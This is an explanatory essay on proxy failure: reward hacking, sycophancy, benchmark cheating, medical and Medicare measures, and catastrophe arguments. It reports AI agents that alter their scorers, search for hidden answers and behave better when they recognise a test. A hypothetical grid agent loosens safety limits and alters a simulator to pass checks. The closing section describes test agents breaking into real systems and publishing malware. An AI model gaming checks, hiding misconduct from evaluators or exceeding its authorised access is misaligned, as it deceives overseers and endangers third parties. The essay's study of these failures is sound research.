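Suppose someone in a fenced field wants to get as far north as possible, but their faulty compass shows north-east as north. At first they make progress, because walking north-east also takes them north. Then they reach a fence that runs east-south-east. Following it still takes them further north-east, because it runs mostly east, so they seem to be making progress by the compass, even though they are now walking slightly south.

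In one analogy, a walker trying to go north follows an inaccurate compass and reaches a fence. Progress north is the true reward, progress in the compass's direction is the proxy, and the fence is the limit of what the system can do. Before reaching the fence, the system can improve on both rewards at once. Afterwards it can raise the proxy only by moving along the fence, which may lower the true reward. If the fence is tilted 22.5 degrees from due east, a walker whose compass is wrong by less than that will avoid this problem by following the fence in the direction that leads further north.

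Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of policy change falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. The walker's error is 45 degrees, so the threshold is sin 45°, or about 0.71, times the maximum rate. Each step north-east in the open field gains the full 1, but each step along the fence gains only 0.38, so the walker should stop at the fence.

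The rule is cautious because it guards against losses under every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the fence had run north-north-west, each step along it would also have gained 0.38 by the compass, so the rule would still have stopped the walker, even though following the fence would have led almost straight north.

The researchers tested their ideas in small artificial worlds, such as grids and tree-shaped mazes, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Their stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most experiments had no fall to prevent, so the rule often reduced the reward without any benefit.

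A designer might accept that loss where a fall would be disastrous. But the guarantee depends on knowing θ, and a designer who can't measure the target will struggle to estimate the angle between it and the proxy. If the true angle is larger than they thought, the rule can do as badly as having no rule.

### Flattery in language models

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the proxy is the reward model's prediction of what people will approve of.

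In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem begins when developers compress qualities such as truthfulness, tone and safety into a single score. Very different answers can then get the same score. For example, a flawed reward model may rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally highly, and the fabricated one is often easier to produce. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever easily produced features tended to win approval, such as length, an authoritative tone or agreement with the user.

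Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A user who shows a chatbot a bad business plan may prefer the reply that praises it, and a reward model trained on such preferences will score praise highly. A chatbot trained with that reward model learns to give praise, although its developers wanted it to give useful advice.

Developers have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that it had "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though the company added a qualification about "wet blanket" responses. Disagreement is also an imperfect proxy for honesty, and rewarding it too much may produce a chatbot that finds fault with good plans.

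### Cheating on tests

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace human judgements with automatic checks. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can't improve its score by flattering a human judge. But passing the tests is still a proxy for working software, and a program can pass by having the expected answers written into it.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report in *BAITBENCH* that by 2025 researchers had caught models altering the software that scored them and replacing chess engines with dummies. They built three data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts to measure how often agents cheat when they don't have to. In one task, sources such as users recurred across the records, so an agent could do well on the public test by looking up each user's previous results instead of learning the general pattern. That method failed on a hidden test with new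 users.

Across seven agents, 57.1% of runs ended in reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with recurring users and 16.3% on a task with random data, where the honest conclusion was that there was nothing to learn.

In half the runs, the instructions asked for a high score without warning against such shortcuts, so one could argue that the agents did as they were told. In the other half, a rule prohibited the shortcuts, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without it. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they recorded it didn't help either.

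Anthropic has run similar tests using tasks with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and the earlier Opus 4.6. The table compares them with some of the *BAITBENCH* results.

| Test | Model | No warning | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
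| | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |

Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% to 79% of unwarned runs, depending on the test, so no single figure describes how often a model cheats. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, likewise warns against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. It also reports that, on one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

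Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found more direct signs that models have a habit of looking for the answers. Gui gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment where they could not get at the answers, and nearly every model tried to anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the files where that history is stored, and finally searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or for hidden tests. Gui thinks models learned to do this in training environments that leaked the answers, and that it is not a sign of intelligence.

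These results are evidence about whether agents malfunction or pursue something. Random actions would probably not become more specialised as simpler attempts failed. In most of the *BAITBENCH* runs where agents cheated, they named the shortcut or questioned the method in their notes, so they had noticed the problem. If Gui is right, though, this pursuit can be a habit from training and need not involve any plan beyond getting the task marked as done.

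### Lower rates, and models that recognise tests

Newer models have recently cheated less on these tests, although Pan and colleagues' experiments might lead one to expect more cheating as models improve. Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in all four comparisons in the table. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice reported that Anthropic's newest model cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5.

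OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement on a broader measure. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can evidently train models to behave better on such tests, so more capable models do not have to cheat more.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond the tests. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look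 more honest than it is.

Anthropic looked inside its models and found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little about how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to discount a low rate of cheating.

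OpenAI watches for *metagaming*, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The company also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on that reasoning, some of the improvement could come from models revealing less. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

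### Remedies and their limits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose requiring the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the website example, the system could then raise revenue only with attention that nobody was using. But designers often leave attributes out because they did not think of them, and it is hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed.

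Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose that people keep revising the proxy, each time including the attributes where extra resources would do the most good. In the website example, the managers should include revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with attempts to change its goal. These conditions are hard to meet when the robot is fast and capable.

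*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a similar approach, using feedback to correct a faulty reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward passes the test from *Correlated Proxies*, so optimising it does no worse than the baseline. But when people can't recognise a bad result, the feedback may have the same faults as the original reward.

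Developers of language models often limit the search instead. During training on human feedback, they commonly maximise

score from the reward model − β × distance from the original model,

where distance measures how much the chatbot's answers have changed and β sets how heavily to penalise the change. This keeps the chatbot close to the kinds of answers that the reward model learned to judge. Like early stopping, it trades some improvement for safety. If β is too small the chatbot can still exploit the reward model, and if it is too large the chatbot learns little.

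Another option is to let the system optimise and watch for cheating. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants vulnerabilities in 89 programming environments so that software can detect when an agent exploits one. This avoids the need for a judge's opinion, but it catches only the kinds of cheating that the planted vulnerabilities allow.

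Gui believes that models learn to cheat from training tasks that leak their answers. If so, developers could fix the tasks, which would be a more lasting solution than a warning in the prompt. But the developers would have to find the leaks before the models did, and the models get far more attempts.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) suggests keeping preferences out of training where possible. A developer would train a model only to estimate probabilities accurately, and users would apply their own values to the estimates. For example, a doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm should act whenever the probability of illness is at least 10%. Another doctor could use the same model with a different threshold. Gans shows that, under certain conditions, this approach is at least as good as building one set of preferences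 into the model. He also shows that training on human feedback can amplify the faults of a misaligned reward. The advantage of keeping preferences out of training can disappear if people find the probabilities too difficult to use.

This approach still needs the model to predict the right outcome, so it would not have fixed the health-risk algorithm.

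## Whether a mismeasured target and an exploited reward are the same failure

The two failures may not be the same, since a remedy for flattering chatbots could leave the health-risk algorithm's bias unchanged. One way to check is to make each system better at its proxy and see what happens to the target.

### What improvement does

The unfairness in the health-risk algorithm came from using cost as the label, as in the example of groups that cost $1,000 and $700 per condition. Even a perfect forecast of cost would reproduce that unfairness, so making the algorithm more accurate would not have helped the patients it passed over.

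*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) finds the same thing with diabetes. Participants in a national American health survey had blood tests, so the researchers could compare doctors' diagnoses with who actually had the disease. They trained a model to predict diagnoses from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. Its scores underestimated the true risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that used the scores would test too few people, with the largest shortfall in those groups.

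Predicting the proxy more accurately can increase this kind of harm. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues added information to a model that predicts medical costs, it identified fewer of the sickest patients.

Reward hacking is different because the harm depends on how capable the agent is. In the traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the proxy was faulty throughout, but only the larger, more capable agents learned to exploit it by parking on the ramp.

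The difference arises because a predictive model can do no better than match its label perfectly, while an agent searches for options that score higher, and there may always be one that nobody thought of when choosing the proxy. Wang and colleagues add that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of answers that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable.

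### Picking the best of many

A stronger search does not always do harm. Suppose a reader scores a pile of manuscripts and a publisher picks the one with the highest score. The manuscripts' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the manuscript's true quality plus an independent error from the same distribution.

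Quality and error have the same variance, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. If *e* is the average highest value among *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score averages √2 × *e*, and the winner's quality averages half of that, or *e* ÷ √2.

| Manuscripts | Best quality in the pile | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
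| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

As the pile grows, the reader overrates the winner by more and more, yet the publisher gets better books. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, separates two kinds of loss that are easy to confuse here. The publisher's loss relative to the best manuscript in the pile grows from less than half a point to 1.3, but its results relative to picking at random improve each time the pile grows.

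Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula that also covers errors that depend on quality. Let *a* be the variance of the true value, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* the covariance between them, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected true value is roughly

*m* × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

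For the publisher, *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, which gives half of *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign". Among the very highest scorers, the score is almost useless for telling which manuscript is better, but raising the threshold still raises the average quality of the manuscripts above it.

### Errors with heavy tails

The publisher's luck depends on huge errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution. Suppose the chance of an error greater than *x* is 1 ÷ *x*², for any *x* above 1. Among 1,000 manuscripts, the largest error will then typically be around 30, while the best quality is still only about 3. The winner will nearly always be the manuscript with the largest error, whatever its quality.

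With these errors, the winning manuscript's quality averages about 0.7 in a pile of 10, 0.08 in a pile of 1,000 and 0.01 in a pile of 100,000. In the largest pile, the winner is on average hardly better than a manuscript picked at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the true value has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, as in the 1 ÷ *x*² example, selecting harder improves the true value at first, but the true value then falls back to what it would have been with no selection. They also derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than anyone could expect from a measure of teaching or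 medical need.

Even then, the publisher does no worse than someone who picks at random, because a better manuscript always has a better chance of winning as long as the errors are independent of quality. For selection to do worse than chance, the errors have to depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and selecting harder makes the expected result worse without limit. Restaurant ratings would be a milder case if the worst restaurants bought the most reviews.

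Which case applies to real AI systems is an empirical question. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two small open reward models. The scores these models gave to an ordinary chatbot's answers looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors were not heavy-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But the researchers think that errors in practice depend on the true value, and their guarantee of a good outcome does not cover that case.

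### When people act on the score

A mismeasured target can turn into an exploited reward once someone gains by raising the score. A video site that ranks videos by clicks starts with a measurement problem, because people click on things they don't enjoy. Then creators learn which titles attract clicks, and the ranking system learns which videos do. Users' preferences may also change.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose wishes drift towards whatever the site has already shown them. The designer knew about the drift but assumed that users hold to their own preferences ten times more strongly than they do. The researchers then tried 100,000 settings for the recommendation system. Across these settings, the designer's estimate of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The setting with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of only 986. Another setting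 would have achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539.

The simulation's designer made only one mistake, misestimating a single number, but selecting the best setting turned that mistake into a disaster. The simulation is far too simple to be strong evidence about real platforms, and the researchers do not present it as such.

In the United States, for example, Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member of their Medicare Advantage plans, and the amount is higher for members with more recorded illness. Without the higher payments, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But the payments also let insurers earn more by recording more diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments.

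The problem has continued, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. It estimates that in 2024, risk scores for people in private plans were about 14% higher than for similar people in traditional Medicare because of how diagnoses were recorded. For 2026 it projects a difference of 10%. The government will reduce the scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, but they will still be about 4% too high, which will cost Medicare $22 billion.

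Some of the extra diagnoses are fraudulent, but others are real illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to write down. A plan's records can therefore be more accurate than traditional Medicare's and still lead to overpayment. Inflation also varies by insurer. Eight insurers had scores inflated by more than 20% in 2024, while 16% of members were in plans whose inflation was smaller than the government's reduction.

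Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the health-risk algorithm's bias by predicting chronic conditions as well as cost. But insurers inflate the number of recorded conditions when money depends on it. The measure worked well in the study partly because nobody had been recording conditions to get patients into the programme.

Correcting a measure that people already exploit is harder than choosing a better label at the start. Much of the projected fall from 14% to 10% comes from a new payment formula, which dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes that were especially easy to exploit. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, discuss a more optimistic estimate, which puts the remaining inflation at 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Adler and colleagues think this estimate probably overstates the benefit, because it applies the new formula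 to records from 2022, before insurers could adapt to it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI training. When developers correct one known bias in a reward, the system may start to exploit other features that correlate with it, even under moderate optimisation. For example, a chatbot that is no longer rewarded for long answers might start writing overconfident ones.

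### Who is harmed, and who would notice

The two failures also tend to differ in whom they harm and how easily anyone can detect them.

| | Mismeasured target | Exploited reward |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm begins | As soon as someone uses the score | When a person or system finds a way to score well and do badly |
| Effect of getting better at the proxy | The gap stays, and may widen | The harm appears or grows |
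| Who is harmed | Groups for whom the proxy understates the target | Often everyone who depends on the target |
| Whether the average reveals it | Often not | Usually, if someone measures the target |
| Whether the designer's goal was sound | Often in dispute | Usually assumed |

An average can hide worsening harm to a group. Suppose two equal-sized groups have the same distribution of medical need, but the proxy scores everyone in group B half a standard deviation too low. If a programme accepts everyone who scores above group A's average, group B gets 38% of the places. If it accepts only people at least two standard deviations above that average, group B's share falls to 21%, and at three standard deviations to 15%. The average need of the people enrolled rises with each stricter cutoff, so a manager who looked only at that average would think the programme was improving.

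Researchers who plot average true reward against optimisation, as Karwowski and colleagues did, would miss this harm too. A fairness audit, by contrast, compares groups, so it would not detect the problem if a chatbot gave equally bad advice to everyone.

Alignment researchers' mathematics can still represent people whom a proxy leaves out. Neth points out that one of the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem could be a person's well-being. Neth also shows that optimisation can make things worse immediately, without improving them first, so a manager who waits for results to peak before looking for an exploited reward may wait too long.

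In the Medicare case, many people each bear a small part of the cost. MedPAC estimates that higher payments to private plans, partly because of inflated diagnoses, add about $175 a year to each beneficiary's premiums. People in traditional Medicare pay this too, although they don't get the extra benefits the payments help fund.

Whether a proxy has failed can depend on whose goal it was meant to serve. If a video company wants advertising revenue, clicks may be an excellent proxy even if they make users miserable. Inflated diagnoses likewise benefit insurers, so the measure has failed only for the government. A better proxy can correct a mistake, but a designer who knowingly accepts harm to users has no reason to adopt one.

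### What Goodhart's law leaves out

One could reply that all these cases are examples of Goodhart's law. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes perhaps the strongest case for this single explanation, and applies it to economics, AI, addiction and the evolution of sexual displays. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for each dead rat, and later for each tail. People began cutting off tails and letting the rats go, and some bred rats for the reward.

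John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy in a way that increases it, and when the situation is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. This describes reward hacking and inflated diagnoses well.

The hospital used the health-risk algorithm to select patients by predicted cost, which was a poor measure of Black patients' needs before anyone used it as a target. This gave patients no reason to become more expensive, and the researchers did not find that the relationship between cost and illness had broken down. The case therefore does not fit John and colleagues' account, in which an imperfect proxy is the starting point and the failure is what happens next. AI ethics researchers hold that the imperfection can be the whole harm.

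*Building less-flawed metrics* distinguishes measures that people exploit, which Campbell described, from statistical relationships that break down, which Goodhart described. The two are often given the same label. Neither man was describing a stable relationship that is unfair all along.

Both failures require a gap between proxy and target. But the usual advice about Goodhart's law is to lower the stakes, change the measure often, or optimise less, and none of these would have revealed that the hospital's measure undercounted Black patients' needs.

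### How to tell which failure has occurred

Researchers can test whether a label is at fault by replacing the model's predictions with what actually happened. For the hospital, they could rank patients by their real costs the following year. If Black and White patients with the same costs were still not equally ill, even a model that predicted costs perfectly would not close the gap. This test requires a separate measure of the target, such as blood tests, but not an experiment.

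To detect exploitation, researchers need to vary how strongly the proxy is optimized. With a chatbot, they could take the answer the reward model scores highest out of 10 and the one it scores highest out of 1,000, and have experts who did not help train the reward model judge both. If the higher-scoring answers are worse, the search is exploiting the reward. With people, researchers can compare incentives, as Geruso and Layton did by comparing a system in which diagnoses raise payments with one in which they mostly don't.

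Audits can help, but they may catch only one of the two failures. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* explains that government auditors take a small sample of members from an insurer's contract and look for diagnoses without supporting evidence. The auditors may find illnesses that the insurer invented, but they do not look for illnesses that nobody recorded, which are the ones that make a label unfair.

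Sometimes both failures occur together, and their effects are hard to separate. MedPAC projects $76 billion in higher payments for 2026 and attributes $57 billion of that to "favorable selection", the tendency of private plans to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. This can happen without anyone inflating a diagnosis, because the scores are wrong about some people. But an insurer may also exploit the error by designing benefits that put off people whose scores are too low. MedPAC says the available data often do not allow it to separate the causes.

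A hospital that switched from predicting cost to predicting chronic conditions could check for both problems. It could compare blood tests between Black and White patients with the same score. Later, if recorded diabetes increased, it could check the newly diagnosed patients' blood sugar at the time of diagnosis. Normal results would suggest staff were inflating the count, while high ones would mean the hospital was finding illness it used to miss.

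## Whether proxy failures lead to catastrophe as systems grow more capable

A hospital that compares its records with blood tests can catch a bad proxy and replace it. People who fear a catastrophe expect that a very capable system will one day pursue a bad proxy and that nobody will manage to replace the proxy in time. AI ethics researchers accept some of the claims behind this expectation.

### The argument, premise by premise

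| Premise | Where AI ethics researchers stand |
|---|---|
| 1. People give AI systems objectives that capture only part of what they want. | They accept this and have documented it in detail. |
| 2. Some systems pursue those objectives effectively, including in ways nobody intended. | Many stop here. Raji and colleagues doubted that the industry could build such systems, and Bender calls the actions of AI agents random. |
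| 3. Those systems can act widely in the world. | They agree that institutions deploy AI carelessly, but Hanna stresses that people choose what to connect it to, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising high-stakes uses. |
| 4. People do not correct the errors in time. | Their own cases support this, at least for harm to people with little power. |
| 5. The loss is enormous and permanent, up to human extinction. | Many reject this, including some who accept that AI does serious harm. |

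Some of the best evidence that AI ethics researchers have concerns how slowly harmful systems are corrected. Michigan was slow to clear Brian Russell of fraud, and biased health algorithms stayed in use after the *Science* study. But the people who could have fixed those systems were not the ones suffering from them. An AI system that endangered everyone would also endanger executives and regulators, who would presumably act faster. On the other hand, a capable agent, unlike a risk score, might stop a developer from retraining it.

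Two people can agree on all but one of the argument's five premises and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose both give four of the premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, but disagree about whether systems will pursue their objectives effectively. If one gives that premise 90% and the other gives it 1%, the first gets a 59% chance of catastrophe by this route and the second gets 0.7%.

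### Why competence could be the danger

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove part of the argument. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score a system only by the outcome it produces. Such objectives are attractive because a developer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Developers can instead score the system's actions, as when they train it to imitate people.

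Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. One is the *contemporary value*, the best average result that behaviour can achieve when it contains no information about the world or about what the system's designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has no such information in its behaviour, so it falls over and lies there. The contemporary value is roughly the value of the world before anyone put the system to work.

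For the other baseline, the robot is superintelligent and knows its surroundings thoroughly, but its objective is unrelated to what the designer wants, such as maximising an arbitrary score computed from its camera images. The robot would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people live in. The best average result from pursuing an unrelated objective is the *primordial value*, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be far lower than the first baseline. They call a system's performance catastrophic if its average result falls below a safety threshold set between the two values.

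This is why random or simple behaviour is safe in their model while extraordinary competence is not. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent made random changes, the company's engineers would hardly ever accept one. But a highly capable agent might be rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce outages by loosening the limits, and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. These changes would increase its reward, but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

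An engineer who noticed this could change the reward to rule it out. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but they think a capable agent has too many other ways to fail for anyone to list in advance.

Whether an incompetent system is harmless depends on how much authority people give it. Michigan's fraud detector was incompetent, but it hurt thousands of people because the state acted on its output. The model fits an agent that has to find its own way to cause harm, but it fits badly where an institution has already agreed to do whatever the software recommends.

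### How much a designer would have to specify

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

information needed ≥ *D* ÷ *a*.

Here *D* is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome, so it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. *a* is the highest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any one outcome if it tried.

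Dividing by *a* matters because the agent may find that any given safe outcome is impossible, so the designer has to list alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to list about a million.

For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test results. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions, which is more than any designer could supply.

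Those figures are guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them. In the simplest version of the model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result, the minimum is about four million bits. That is half a megabyte, smaller than many phone photos. Half a megabyte might still not be enough, but the theorem would no longer show that the task is hopeless.

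The terabytes are also the amount of information needed to describe one outcome in full. Singling out a safe outcome takes far less information if safe outcomes are common. Much therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among those a very capable system could bring about, and nobody has measured that.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome says nothing about any other. But someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share the same value. They argue that such grouping hardly helps if the outcomes in a group tend to be achievable or impossible together. But if one broad group, such as "the grid keeps running much as it does now", were nearly always achievable and reliably safe, the list of alternatives could have a single entry.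 The designer would still face a smaller version of the original problem, because that group would have to be described without leaving a loophole.

### When the assumptions fail

In the theorem, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its surroundings and never revises it. Real developers can watch what an agent does and correct it, and the agent can ask when it is unsure. Marklund and colleagues expect this to reduce the burden on the designer, but they leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision can work, but they assume that people can correct the robot in time, which still needs evidence.

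The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and always finds the behaviour that scores highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that a weaker agent can be useful. However little information the designer supplies, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a better result than the contemporary value, provided that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Their method penalises the agent for straying from a harmless starting point, much as developers penalise a chatbot for straying from its original model. The proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists, but not how to find it or how much better the result will be.

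Most importantly for current AI, developers often stop training a system early and release it without further learning. The released model does not explicitly maximise any objective, but some researchers worry that it may behave as though it does. Marklund and colleagues say future work should establish when such systems are safe. Their theorem covers the objectives that companies use in training, but it does not determine how the released systems will behave.

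Even if every assumption holds, "catastrophe" here means a poor result by the designer's own standards. A ruined electricity grid would qualify, and so might something much worse, but the mathematics does not deal specifically with extinction or count harm to people the designer doesn't care about. The paper also concedes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. It gives a reason to expect the danger to grow with capability but does not assess how capable systems have become.

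### The functionality argument in 2026

Raji and colleagues based their functionality argument on failures from 2021 and earlier. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* measures more directly what agents can do. It gives them freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026.

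An agent that completes two in five professional projects can often carry out objectives people give it, which removes much of the support for the claim that the industry cannot build such systems. But it still fails on most projects, and doing good freelance work requires far less capability than overpowering people.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar mixture when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that METR had not seen any public model solve. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with its 38 tasks, but thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and when people let it decide how to measure success on an open-ended research task, it chose poor proxies.

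Ordinary products still fail users on simple tasks, even when a related model does excellent freelance work. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical voting questions. NPR reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate for Anthropic's Claude was one in three. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

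Public agencies may also see little benefit from the newest models. For example, a better chatbot would not have fixed the bad records behind Idaho's disability formula. The functionality argument remains as useful as it was in 2022 for anyone protecting benefit claimants or voters.

Evidence about typical systems is less useful for ruling out a catastrophe, because that depends on the most capable ones. Unreliability does offer some protection. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it will finish only 37% of the time. But an agent that can try again needs much less reliability. If it succeeds in only 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. Whether it gets that many attempts depends largely on whether someone notices the failures and stops it.

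### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several AI agents broke into real computer systems during testing. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three such incidents, found by searching 141,006 test runs. In September, it published a longer assessment that added a fourth. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test configuration gave it access.

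In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

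In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped at once. That may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns from earlier points.

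Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. Over runs of 10 to 34 hours, their errors of interpretation tended to support continuing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents act randomly. The testers wanted to measure hacking skill without hurting anyone. They used the hidden information as a proxy for that skill, but their instructions never said which systems were off limits.

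These models, like the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, reached systems their testers had meant to keep them out of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

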